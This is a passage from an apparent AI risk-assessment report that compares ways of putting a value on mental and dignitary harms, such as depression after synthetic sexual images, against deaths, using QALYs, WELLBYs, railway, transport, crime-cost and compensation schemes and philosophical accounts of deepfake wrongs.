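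NICE never adopted the 2018 set, because an independent review questioned how the researchers had conducted some of the interviews and modelled the answers. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) note that these criticisms remain contested. NICE asked for a new study instead, which Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) published this spring as *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The new value set draws on interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 British adults, who between them valued 102 health states. NICE has adopted it as the standard for all adult evaluations since 27 August 2026.

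Anxiety and depression count for more in the new value set, relative to the other dimensions, than they did in the old one. Usual activities, which depression often disrupts, also count for more. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, mobility and self-care count for less, while pain still counts the most.

The new value set does not necessarily give mental illness more weight against death. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found that it gives most health states higher scores, within a narrower range. The average over all possible profiles rises from 0.137 to 0.322, partly because the new set drops the 0.269 penalty for extreme problems. When states of illness score closer to full health, any non-fatal harm looks smaller relative to a death.

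Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions to see how much difference this makes. The measured benefit of cancer treatments, which mostly extend life, rose by 12.5 per cent on average. The benefit of 11 treatments that improved life without extending it fell by 37.5 per cent. If case C also shrank by 37.5 per cent, it would take 1.6 times as many cases to equal one death. The fall would probably be smaller for depression. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) lists the conditions those 11 treatments were for, which include migraine, psoriasis and sleep apnoea but no mental illness, and the extra weight on anxiety and depression should offset some of the fall.

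As a rough check, the 2018 decrements give a loss of 0.167 QALYs a year for moderate depression with moderate problems in usual activities, so one death equals about 84 cases. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 people with both five-level sets and found that the new set gives slightly higher scores to people without severe problems, mainly because of how it values anxiety, depression and pain. So the figure under the new set is probably a little above 84.

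For milder distress, the five-level questionnaire matters more than the new weights. On the three-level form, a slightly anxious person has to tick either "not anxious", which counts as no loss, or "moderately anxious", which counts as a loss of 0.152 a year. Many seem to tick "not anxious". In the Health Survey for England, 59.6 per cent of adults reported full health on the three-level form in 2014, and 44.6 per cent did on the five-level form in 2017. Among people aged 16 to 24, the gap was 20 percentage points. The samples and years differed, so the change of form may not explain the whole gap. Still, an assessor who used old three-level data could easily record no loss for many people in case B.

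The exchange rates also depend on whether future years are discounted and on the assumption that victims would otherwise be in full health. NICE discounts future years at 3.5 per cent, which cuts 70 years to about 26 and lowers the first exchange rate from 74 to about 31. *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, which uses the new weights, reports an average score of 0.827 and finds that problems with anxiety and depression are most common among young women. If victims started from that average instead of full health, both the illness and the death would result in the loss of fewer QALYs.

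These weights are all for adults, but many victims of synthetic sexual abuse are children. NICE does not recommend any particular measure for children. Researchers are working on British weights for a children's version of the EQ-5D. Until those appear, an assessor who applies adult weights to a fourteen-year-old should say so. Each value set is also specific to one country, so a company with users worldwide has to choose one or check its results against several.

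### Whose judgement counts

NICE requires its weights to come from a representative sample of the public, partly because the public pays for the health service and anyone may come to need it. Similar reasoning applies to AI systems that almost everyone uses or is exposed to. But most members of the public have never had the condition they are valuing and may imagine it inaccurately.

Patients usually rate their own condition as no worse than the public does, and often as better, but depression is an exception. In 2009, Jeffrey Pyne and colleagues compared the general public's valuations of depression with those of patients from primary care and specialist mental health services. Currently depressed patients rated depression as worse than the public did. The study was cross-sectional, so it did not follow anyone into or out of illness. CEARCH calculated the 20 per cent difference from this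 study.

Raising the loss in the first version of case C by 20 per cent increases it from 0.94 to 1.13 QALYs and lowers the exchange rate from 74 to 62. Ticking a different box changes the result much more. The adjustment also calls for care, because trade-off questions ask people how much life they would give up, and a reduced wish to live is a symptom of depression. Depressed patients may know better than anyone how bad the illness is, or the illness may be making them value their remaining years less. Both are probably true to some extent.

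The larger problem may be how the public imagines physical conditions. Paul Dolan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 2008 that people who imagine having a disability focus on it and on the shock of acquiring it. People who live with the disability spend much of the day thinking about other things, and after a while many feel nearly as well as they did before. Anxiety and depression are harder to get used to because they directly affect a person's thoughts and feelings. People also adapt poorly to chronic pain, so the contrast is not purely between mental and physical conditions.

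In 2012, Dolan and Robert Metcalfe compared trade-off values with the life satisfaction of people who had various health problems. In the 1997 British weights, some problems with walking lower the value of a year of life by 0.150 and moderate anxiety or depression lowers it by 0.152, so the public treated them as about equally bad. But moderate anxiety or depression was associated with a drop in life satisfaction roughly ten times as large as the drop for some problems with walking.

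Counting moderate depression as ten times as bad as some difficulty walking would change the order of harms in a risk assessment. Suppose one AI product leaves 1,000 people with some difficulty walking and another leaves 200 people moderately depressed for the same length of time. The first product does about five times as much harm by the old trade-off weights, but the second does about twice as much when harm is measured by life satisfaction. The factor of ten comes from comparing different people, however, and depressed people may give low ratings to everything, including parts of their lives that the illness has not damaged. It is therefore better used as a sensitivity test than as a correction to every case.

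Reported wellbeing can understate a harm because people can get used to things that nobody should have to put up with. A teenager who comes to expect that classmates will circulate fake pictures of her may report being fairly satisfied with life, but the pictures would still be a serious harm. This is one of the better arguments for counting the public's judgement as well as the victim's.

Results depend on the question asked as well as on who answers it. OHE notes that in a time trade-off, people make choices about their own health, whereas a health service decides about other people's. When researchers ask how the service should treat patients near the end of life, many respondents would put improving quality of life ahead of extending it, even though the new weights tend to favour extension. The writer of an AI risk framework also decides for others, so surveys on which harms the public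 thinks a company should prevent first would be more directly relevant than any value set.

### WELLBYs and the Treasury's method

A WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If a person's score falls from 8 to 6 and stays there for five years, the loss is 2 × 5 = 10 WELLBYs. Respondents rate their own lives, and researchers compare the ratings of people who have and have not suffered the harm, so nobody has to imagine a condition or decide whether it is a matter of health. The rating can reflect shame, lost friends or a ruined job search as well as illness.

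The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the Treasury's standard value of £70,000 per QALY. The Treasury scores a healthy person at 8 and a state as bad as being dead at 1, so a QALY is worth seven WELLBYs and each WELLBY is worth £10,000. The higher figure comes from research on how much extra income it takes to raise life satisfaction by one point.

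If case C lowers life satisfaction by two points for five years, the Treasury's method gives a value of £130,000. The first QALY description, at £70,000 per QALY, gives about £66,000. The two estimates would agree if depression lowered life satisfaction by about 1.3 points and the assessor used the Treasury's lower figure.

Comparing the illness with a death also requires assuming a neutral point, the score at which being alive is no better or worse than being dead. The loss from a death is the number of years lost multiplied by the difference between the person's score and the neutral point. The next table shows how many five-year cases equal one death, depending on how many points each victim loses. It assumes that the person who died would have scored 8 for another 70 years.

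| Neutral point | WELLBYs lost through one death | Cases per death: 1 point lost | 2 points lost | 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 112 | 56 | 37 |
| 1 (Treasury) | 490 | 98 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | 420 | 84 | 42 | 28 |
| 5 | 210 | 42 | 21 | 14 |

The exchange rate varies by a factor of eight across the table, from 112 to 14 cases per death. This variation affects some decisions but not others. For 10,000 such cases, the total is equivalent to between 89 and 714 deaths, which is above a threshold of 50 deaths on every assumption. For 1,000 cases, the range is 9 to 71, so the choice of assumptions determines whether the total exceeds the threshold.

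### Objections to life-satisfaction scales

The neutral point is the hardest of these choices because it depends on what makes a life worth living as well as on data. CEARCH notes that the average score in Kenya is 4.4, so putting the point at 5, the middle of the scale, would imply that the average Kenyan would be better off dead. Very few people in Kenya or anywhere else would accept that. Putting it at 0 has the opposite problem, since it implies that no life can be worse than death. In a small British feasibility study in 2018, respondents placed the point at about 2 on average, close to the Treasury's 1. An assessor can reasonably use 1 or 2 and test 0 and 5. The neutral point isn't needed when nobody dies, since comparing depression with a broken leg takes only the two drops in life satisfaction.

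The scale also has a floor, so someone who scores 1 can fall by only one point, however much more ill they become. CEARCH therefore doubts that WELLBYs capture the full harm of severe depression or psychosis. The same objection applies to QALYs and DALYs, which have their own limits. The health economist Derek Foster has proposed a similar measure, confusingly named the WELBY, that can measure states worse than death, but it is still at the research stage. The floor probably won't matter much for most victims of synthetic sexual abuse, but it may matter a great deal for the small number of chatbot users who become psychotic.

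Sceptics also doubt that one person's 6 means the same as another's, or that a fall from 8 to 7 is as bad as a fall from 3 to 2. There is some evidence that the scores are informative. Average life satisfaction rises with average income across countries, which would not happen if people only compared themselves with their neighbours. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people's ratings of their jobs, marriages, homes and health predicted whether they would later leave a job or a partner, move house or go to hospital, and that the relationship was close to linear. This supports treating the points as roughly equal in size, but does not prove that two people with the same score feel equally good. Trade-off methods have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues cite recent critics who question whether people's answers to trade-off questions can support comparisons between people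 at all.

Converting other results into WELLBYs poses a more practical danger. Chatbot trials tend to report scores on symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which rates depression from 0 to 27. Some analysts convert these scores using standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, and assume that a change of one standard deviation in symptoms equals a change of one standard deviation in life satisfaction. CEARCH gives the example of a severely depressed person whose score improves from 24 to 12. This is a change of about three standard deviations, but the person is probably still among the most depressed 5 per cent of the population. Three standard deviations of life satisfaction are about 6.5 points, so the conversion implies that this person is now more satisfied with life than most people. CEARCH recommends avoiding conversion where possible and reporting the result in its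 original form, such as years of depression averted. A risk assessment would therefore record how many people became ill, and for how long, before choosing any common unit.

People may also adjust their answers to what they think the researcher wants. Patients in a trial may report feeling better out of gratitude, and people suing a company may report feeling worse. A control group helps, especially if participants don't know which group they are in, but it is hard to keep them from knowing when the harm is a picture of themselves.

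### Wider questionnaires

Two other measures cover more than the EQ-5D but are more specific than a single question about life satisfaction. The first is the nine-item short form of the EQ-HWB, from the same family of questionnaires. It separates anxiety from depression, which the EQ-5D combines into one question, and adds loneliness, exhaustion, clear thinking and control over one's life. Loneliness and loss of control are among the most common complaints about chatbots and image abuse, so it fits those harms better than the EQ-5D does. But the questionnaire is still new. *Psychometric properties of the experimental and modified EQ-HWB and EQ-HWB-9* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of it in Chinese patients with anxiety or depression. For now, it makes sense to use it alongside the EQ-5D, not as a replacement.

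The ICECAP measures are less tied to health. They are based on the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen's idea that what matters is what people are able to do and be, whether or not they have learned to be content with less. The adult version covers five abilities: feeling settled and secure; having love, friendship and support (attachment); being independent (autonomy); achieving things; and enjoying oneself. A victim who has recovered from depression but no longer trusts friends, or has stopped going out, could lose points on ICECAP while scoring close to full health on the EQ-5D.

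ICECAP scores run from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. Researchers derived the weights by asking people which items in a description were best and worst, without asking them to trade away years of life. Respondents therefore never compared any state with death. An assessor could place death at 0 because the dead have no capabilities, but any exchange rate between ICECAP scores and deaths would rest on the assessor's assumption. The measure is more useful for comparing non-fatal harms, or for showing that a harm with a small QALY loss has still reduced people's capabilities.

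Its autonomy item measures independence in daily life rather than control over one's body, image or name, so it captures only part of a dignitary harm. All of these questionnaires also rely on self-report, so the person in case A, who never learns that the image exists, would give the same answers as before.

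## Exchange rates already used in safety rules, crime costing and compensation

Many public bodies already decide how much weight to give mental injury relative to bodily injury, because they have to divide budgets and settle claims. Their rules imply exchange rates between the two, which show that such comparisons are practical. But the rates differ widely, and some result from choices that would make little sense for an AI system.

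### Weighted injuries on Britain's railways

Britain's mainline railways measure harm with an index called fatalities and weighted injuries, which counts each death as one and each lesser harm as a fraction of a death. The definitions appear in *GB mainline railway*, a glossary from RSSB, the industry's safety body.

| Harm | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|
| Specified injury to a worker, such as an amputation or most broken bones | 8 |
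| Injury that sends a passenger straight to hospital from the site | 40 |
| Other injury that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 |
| Shock or trauma that keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days | 100 |
| Any other physical injury | 1,000 |
| Any other shock or trauma | 1,000 |

The index treats a mental injury and a minor bodily injury as equal if both keep a worker away for the same length of time, but only bodily injuries can move up to higher bands. If a driver sees someone die on the track and never works again, the mental injury counts as a hundredth of a death, the same as if the driver had returned after eight days. A colleague's broken wrist counts as an eighth of a death, or 12.5 times as much.

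The index always counts a passenger's mental injury as a thousandth of a death, however long it lasts. The person in case C, with a lasting mental illness, would get the same weight as someone shaken for an afternoon. The index also counts shock only in people without a physical injury, so if a passenger is bruised in a derailment and then has years of flashbacks, it counts only the bruise.

Until January 2021, the railways sorted trauma by its cause. Trauma from witnessing a death or a train accident counted as a two-hundredth of a death, and trauma from other causes, such as verbal assault, as a thousandth. The railways changed the categories mainly to match those in the national rules on reporting injuries, according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). As a result, the weight for a passenger traumatised by a derailment fell by a factor of five, while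 the weight for a worker who spent more than a week off after the same derailment doubled.

These weights affect what companies spend. RSSB explains in its guidance on managing risk that companies calculate the benefit of a safety measure by multiplying the expected reduction in the index by the value of preventing a fatality, and that they must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. Sparing 1,000 passengers from trauma therefore justifies as much spending as preventing one death. The rail regulator, ORR, also uses the index to measure actual harm, according to its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025*.

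British road statistics use a cruder scale. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* classes shock as "slight", along with bruises and sprains, and the loss of an arm or leg as "moderately serious".

### Fractions of a statistical life in US transport

American transport agencies express injuries as fractions of the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department last updated in March 2026, sets the current value at $14.2 million.

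The fractions come from a six-level scale of bodily injury. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses the values below.

| Worst injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | – |
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
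| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |

Researchers rated each type of accidental injury in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), based on its severity and duration, then averaged the ratings within each severity level. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that the department would have preferred to ask people what they would pay to avoid each injury, but such estimates usually exist only for an average injury that causes someone to miss a day of work.

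The scale has no level for mental injury. If someone develops post-traumatic stress after a crash but has no bodily injury, analysts count the loss as zero. The ratings may include some of the distress that usually accompanies a bad injury, but analysts apply only one fraction to each person, based on their worst bodily injury. FMCSA also takes its injury data from police reports, and an officer at the roadside can't record an illness that starts a month later.

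The method does not require this omission. The fractions come from QALYs, so the department could calculate one for depression in the same way. If case C means losing 1.98 years of healthy life and a young person's death means losing 70, as estimated earlier, the fraction would be about 0.028, or roughly $400,000. That would place case C between a minor and a moderate injury.

### What the Home Office counts when it costs a crime

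The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, does put a price on mental injury. For each type of crime, its analysts Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, list the injuries that victims may suffer and calculate for each one

expected cost = likelihood × share of health lost × duration in years × £70,000

where £70,000 is the Treasury's value for a QALY. They call the second term a QALY loss, but take most of the values from the 2015 disability weights. Fear has the weight for mild anxiety, depression the weight for a mild episode, and anxiety or panic attacks the weight for moderate anxiety. Losses that last more than a year are discounted slightly. The calculation for rape is as follows.

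| Harm | Likelihood | Health lost | Duration | Cost if it occurs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 60% | 3.0% | 1.25 years | £2,620 | £1,570 |
| Depression | 22% | 14.5% | 1 year | £10,150 | £2,230 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 42% | 13.3% | 3 years | £27,520 | £11,560 |
| Bruises, cuts, broken bones and other bodily injuries | 1–23% each | 0.2–11% | Days or weeks | £0–£830 | £70 |
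| Total | | | | | £15,430 |

Haslam and colleagues' published figure is £26,340. The other £10,900 presumably comes from harms they count only for rape: drug abuse, alcohol abuse, eating disorders and sexual dysfunction. They don't list the likelihoods of these harms, but the first three cost between £76,000 and £163,000 per case, so a 3 per cent chance of each would account for the difference.

Bodily injury makes up less than 1 per cent of the total, so this is almost purely a valuation of mental harm. It may be too low because it is based on mild depression lasting one year. Case C, with moderate depression for five years, involves nearly fourteen times as much lost health. The formula also has no term for the violation itself, so a woman who was raped and had none of the listed injuries would add nothing to the cost.

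Haslam and colleagues value the harm to a homicide victim at £2,247,260, equal to the harm from about 85 rapes or about 534 "other sexual offences" (£4,210 each). These ratios use only physical and emotional harm, which is the right part of the estimate for comparing severity. The full cost of a rape, including lost output, police time and courts, was £48,000. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026), a set of amendments from the same day, reduces this to £42,200 because of newer data on police costs but leaves the harm to victims unchanged.

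The analysts estimate that other sexual offences cause a total of about £7.9 billion of physical and emotional harm in a year, roughly five times the £1.5 billion for homicide, because these offences are so common.

### Applying crime costs to online abuse

The government's impact assessment for the bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023 applied unit costs of this kind to online harm, multiplying estimated numbers of offences by a cost per offence. Nobody could predict how much abuse the law would prevent, so officials used break-even analysis to find the smallest reduction in harm that would cover the cost of regulation.

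Borrowing a cost from another crime is reasonable when the victims suffer similar harm, but the estimate then depends heavily on which crime is chosen. Haslam and colleagues assume that anxiety lasts three years after a violent crime and two months after a non-violent one. For crimes that may be either, they use the average, about 19 months.

| If synthetic sexual abuse counts as | Anxiety lasts | Cost of one case of anxiety | Cases equal to one homicide |
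|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 3 years | £27,520 | 82 |
| Sometimes violent, like "other sexual offences" | 1.58 years | £14,660 | 153 |
| Non-violent, like burglary and fraud | 0.167 years | £1,550 | 1,450 |

An analyst who follows the labels would probably choose the last row, because making a fake image involves no physical force. But that row's short duration comes from research on victims of crimes such as burglary, who don't have to worry that a picture will resurface. It would be better to estimate the duration for victims of image abuse directly, even if the estimate is rough. The choice of row changes the value by a factor of 18, more than any plausible dispute over the weight for anxiety would.

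### Compensation for psychiatric injury and lost limbs

Judges in England and Wales use the Judicial College's *Guidelines* to decide how much to award for pain, suffering and the loss of ordinary pleasures in life. Claimants recover lost earnings and the cost of care separately. The brackets are based on past awards, and the seventeenth edition (2024) includes the following:

| Injury | Bracket | Midpoint |
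|---|---|---|
| Less severe psychiatric injury | £1,880–£7,150 | £4,515 |
| Moderate psychiatric injury | £7,150–£23,270 | £15,210 |
| Severe psychiatric injury | £66,920–£141,240 | £104,080 |
| Severe post-traumatic stress | £73,050–£122,850 | £97,950 |
| Loss of one arm below the elbow | £117,360–£133,810 | £125,585 |

At the midpoints, one amputation below the elbow equals 1.2 severe psychiatric injuries or about eight moderate ones. New editions mostly raise the figures for inflation, so these ratios change little.

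Courts treat severe mental illness as nearly as bad as losing a forearm. The public surveys behind the disability weights rate severe depression as far worse, at 0.658 for a year against 0.039 for a year with a missing arm and a prosthesis. Part of the gap is due to duration, since an arm is gone for life and depression often lifts. Over another 50 years of life, the missing arm adds up to 50 × 0.039 = 1.95 DALYs, or about three years of severe depression, so the two methods are closer than they first appear. A judge can also consider disfigurement and the loss of a hobby or a trade.

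This comparison can't be extended to death. The fixed bereavement award in England and Wales, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020, goes to relatives for their grief. It does not measure the value of the life of the person who died, whom no payment can compensate. If it were treated as the value of a life, one severe psychiatric injury would be as bad as seven deaths.

Sexual abuse is harder to place because awards cover both the wrong and its effects. Since 2022, the *Guidelines* have had separate brackets for sexual and physical abuse, which take account of the abuse itself as well as any psychiatric injury. The Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme of 2012, which pays victims of violent crime from public funds, separates the wrong from its effects more clearly. Its tariff is £11,000 for rape by one attacker, with no diagnosis of mental illness required, and £27,000 for a permanent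 and seriously disabling mental injury. The award for rape alone is therefore about two-fifths of the award for a severe lifelong mental illness. Some of the £11,000 is presumably for ordinary distress, but a victim who never becomes ill still receives it, whereas the Home Office's formula might assign no value to that victim's harm.

### Fixed damages for sexual images

Some laws set a sum that victims can claim without proving what they lost. Since 2022, US federal law has allowed people whose intimate images are disclosed without their consent to sue the person responsible for either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The DEFIANCE bill would extend this right to realistic sexual forgeries, including AI-generated ones, with fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the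 House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended. The Senate passed the reintroduced bill in January 2026 and sent it to the House.

At $150,000 per victim, a statistical life valued at $14.2 million equals about 95 victims, and at $250,000 it equals about 57. Both amounts apply whether or not the victim becomes ill, so the bill would put a price on dignitary harm that health measures leave out. The person in case A would still receive nothing in practice, because nobody can sue over an image they don't know about.

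But it would be a mistake to read $150,000 as Congress's estimate of the harm. Fixed damages also spare victims from having to prove private suffering in public, and they give lawyers a reason to take cases. They are meant to deter as well. An offender who expects to pay only one time in ten will not be deterred by damages equal to the harm, so a legislator who wants the expected payment to match the harm would need

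damages = harm ÷ probability that the offender pays

If the probability is one in ten, damages of $150,000 correspond to a harm of $15,000, and the exchange rate rises from 95 to about 950 victims per life. Nobody knows the probability, but many people who make such images are anonymous or have no money. On the other hand, legislators may have set damages below the harm because they thought a larger sum would be unfair to a teenage defendant.

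### Why the rates disagree

| Practice | Mental or dignitary harm | Number equal to one death | A bodily injury under the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Worker's trauma, more than a week off | 100 | Worker's broken bone: 8 |
| British railways | Passenger's trauma of any length | 1,000 | Passenger sent straight to hospital: 40 |
| US transport | Mental illness without bodily injury | No value | Moderate injury: 21 |
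| UK crime costs | Three years of anxiety after violent crime | 82 | Broken bone: 2,700 |
| UK crime costs | One year of depression after violent crime | 221 | Broken bone: 2,700 |
| UK crime costs | Rape | 85 | Broken bone: 2,700 |
| UK crime costs | Other sexual offence | 534 | Broken bone: 2,700 |
| Judicial College brackets | Severe psychiatric injury | No usable rate | 1.2 cases equal one arm lost below the elbow |
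| DEFIANCE bill | Synthetic sexual image, with or without illness | 95 at face value | None |

The railways and the Home Office disagree on whether trauma or a broken bone is worse. On the railway, one worker's broken bone counts as much as trauma in 12.5 workers. In the crime figures, one case of anxiety after violence counts as much as 33 broken bones, so the two comparisons differ by a factor of more than 400. Haslam and colleagues assume that a fracture heals in six weeks and anxiety lasts three years. The railways put every fracture except those of fingers, thumbs and toes in their highest band for injuries, and ignore how long trauma lasts beyond the first week. Most of the disagreement is therefore about duration, and an assessor can avoid it by recording how long each harm lasts.

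The value of a death also depends on how many years of life the victim is assumed to lose and whether the analyst discounts them. Haslam and colleagues assume that a homicide victim loses 42 years, which discounting reduces to about 32, so one death equals 85 rapes. With the same estimate of harm per rape, a death that takes 70 undiscounted years equals 186 rapes.

The rest of the variation comes from the schemes' different purposes. Rail managers need categories that staff can assign from an incident form. Judges need to treat similar claimants alike, which keeps awards close to earlier ones, and legislators want to change how people behave. Only the crime costs and the US fractions are attempts to measure lost wellbeing or health, and the US fractions omit mental injury. The Home Office's formula is therefore the best of these models for an AI risk assessment, if the assessor replaces its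 likelihoods and durations with ones for the harm in question and records dignitary harm separately.

Copying a rate without that work can determine whether a harm exceeds a risk threshold. For 10,000 victims of synthetic sexual abuse, the rate for railway passengers gives the equivalent of 10 deaths, the rate for other sexual offences gives 19, and the DEFIANCE bill's lower sum at face value gives 105. Only the last exceeds a threshold of 50 deaths. The US Department of Transportation tells its analysts to state the value of injuries and deaths separately as well as together, because the two values come from different methods. If an AI developer did the same, readers could see how much of a total depends on the exchange rate.

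## Harms to dignity that a health measure does not record

The person in case A never learns that the sexual image exists, so there is no harm to count in DALYs or QALYs, yet most people would say that the maker did something wrong. Philosophers disagree about what the wrong is, and their answers affect what an assessor should count. Much depends on what the maker does with the image, which case A leaves open. The maker might keep it private and later delete it, or send it to half of the victim's colleagues, who look at it and never mention it.

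### What the victim loses

The simplest explanation is that the victim loses control over their own sexual image. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their likeness, separate from their interest in avoiding harm. A trespasser who walks through an empty house wrongs the owner, even if the owner loses nothing and never finds out. Philosophers call a wrong that does no harm a bare wronging.

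Kirkpatrick also compares a deepfake (a synthetic picture or recording of a real person) to a forged cheque. Suppose Ann owes Bob £50, and Bob steals her chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. Bob gets only what she owed him, but he has made a decision that was hers to make. Similarly, suppose someone films a body double re-enacting a pornographic actor's published scene, frame by frame, and adds the actor's face. The copy reveals nothing new about the actor and gives no false impression of what the actor has done, so neither privacy nor reputation explains the wrong. Kirkpatrick argues that the copy wrongs the actor because the actor did not authorise this performance.

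de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, proposes a right to digital self-representation. People's faces and voices are so closely tied to who they are that a realistic fake disregards their will if it shows them in a way they would object to. De Ruiter says that a pornographic deepfake wrongs its target even if nobody else sees it. That is slightly different from case A, in which the target doesn't see it either, but the test of whether the person would object gives the same answer. According to Stone, in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the philosopher Claire Benn also holds that such content requires the permission of anyone whose likeness it uses.

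Another explanation is objectification, or treating a person as a thing. In 1995, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguished seven forms of it, including using someone as a tool, ignoring their capacity to decide for themselves, treating them as interchangeable with others and disregarding their feelings. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) applies the idea to sexual deepfakes, which it calls "virtual domination". It describes forum users who ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. The makers attached one woman's face to another's body, and neither woman had any say. Victims can be objectified in this way whether or not they find out.

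The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a status. On his view, modern societies have given everyone a rank that once belonged only to nobles, and each person is entitled to be treated as a member of society in good standing. If colleagues pass around a fake sexual image and take the victim less seriously because of it, the victim loses some of that standing. An assessor could look for evidence of this by testing how such images affect viewers' opinions of the person. But a loss of standing requires an audience, so this account doesn't explain what is wrong with an image that the maker keeps private.

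Rini and Cohen identify a further harm that occurs only when the victim finds out. They recount a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. Johnson didn't expect anyone to believe it but wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen argue that forcing someone to speak about such a thing harms them as a speaker, even if everyone accepts the denial. A teenager who has to tell a head teacher that a nude picture of them is fake is in a similar position. A health measure may pick up the teenager's distress without recording that they were forced to speak.

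### Whether an unfelt harm is a harm

These accounts assume that something can be bad for a person who never experiences its effects. Thomas Nagel defended this in his 1970 essay on death. He argued that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, so it was already bad before they discovered it. Joel Feinberg, who wrote the standard modern study of harm in criminal law, defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. If someone spreads a lie about me among people whose good opinion I value, the lie sets back my interest in my reputation even if I never hear of it.

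People who think that only experiences can be good or bad for someone will reject this, but they can explain why the opposite view is appealing. In ordinary life, secrets tend to come out and betrayed people tend to be treated worse, so it is hard to imagine a betrayal that has no effects. This difficulty may explain some of the reaction to case A, but probably not all of it, since many people still object when the example rules out discovery.

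The philosopher Carl Öhman devised such an example, which Kirkpatrick uses as a test case. A man makes a pornographic video of a woman from pictures she has put online, using technology that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else will see it. Öhman expects most people to think this is wrong, though he admits he has no data. Yet most people accept private sexual fantasies about someone who hasn't agreed to them, and the video here seems to differ little from a fantasy. Öhman calls this conflict the pervert's dilemma.

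He argues that a single private video, considered in isolation, is no worse than a fantasy, but that the practice as a whole is wrong because it helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Kirkpatrick objects that such a video would also wrong a rich, straight, white man, so the role of deepfakes in the oppression of women cannot be the full explanation. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing a sexual deepfake violates the victim's right not to have their social identity tampered with. They find a deepfake that the maker keeps private worrying but not obviously wrong in itself.

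Kirkpatrick thinks the private deepfake video is wrong too because, unlike a fantasy, it turns data about a real person's face and body into an object that exists outside someone's head. Kirkpatrick allows that people may paint or caricature others without permission, because artists interpret their subjects through their own skill. This distinction is hard to defend for sexual images. A photorealistic nude of a colleague, painted by hand from a staff photograph, seems to wrong the colleague in much the same way as a generated one. Kirkpatrick also acknowledges a stalemate with people who don't find private deepfakes objectionable, and offers the theory to those who do.

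The painting suggests that the sexual content matters as well as the technology, but Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that anyone who accepts online sex work cannot consistently think that pornographic deepfakes are worse than other deepfakes. One reply is that consent may matter more for some activities than for others. Most people see nothing wrong with sex between willing adults, but think that forcing someone to have sex is far worse than forcing them to play chess. Räsänen could fairly ask what makes sex special if there is nothing special about selling it. An assessor who finds this challenge persuasive should give a pornographic deepfake the same weight as a deepfake of someone making a racist speech, if both were made without the person's consent.

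Even Kirkpatrick accepts that the private video does not reduce the woman's welfare, and calls it a wrong without a harm. It might still be a harm on Feinberg's definition, if control over one's image counts as an interest. A framework therefore has to specify whether it covers only losses of welfare or also violations of a person's authority over their image. Otherwise, two assessors who agree on all the facts about a private image can still disagree on whether to record it.

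In practice, images also rarely meet Öhman's conditions. Phones get stolen, accounts get hacked and people change their minds about sharing. If one private image in 20 were discovered, and one in ten of those led to the lasting depression in case C, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.01 DALYs per image, or nearly four days of healthy life. The assessor should include this health risk even if private images are not wrong in themselves.

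### Measuring dignity and trading it

Some people object to including dignity in a cost-benefit analysis because nobody can measure it, and others because nobody should trade it for anything else. One objection can be right even if the other is wrong. An assessor can count the people who appear in sexual images without their consent and still believe that no benefit could justify making such an image. A government can also limit what it spends on protecting dignity without having a unit to measure it.

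The argument against trading dignity against other benefits goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people, unlike things with a price, cannot be replaced by something of equal value. Suppose an app that undresses people in photographs has ten million users, who each get £1 of enjoyment from it in a year, and 1,000 victims who never find out. If an assessor adds up the gains and losses, the gains are larger unless each violation counts as a loss of at least £10,000. Someone who treats dignity as a constraint would reject the calculation itself, because enjoyment of this kind cannot justify using people in this way.

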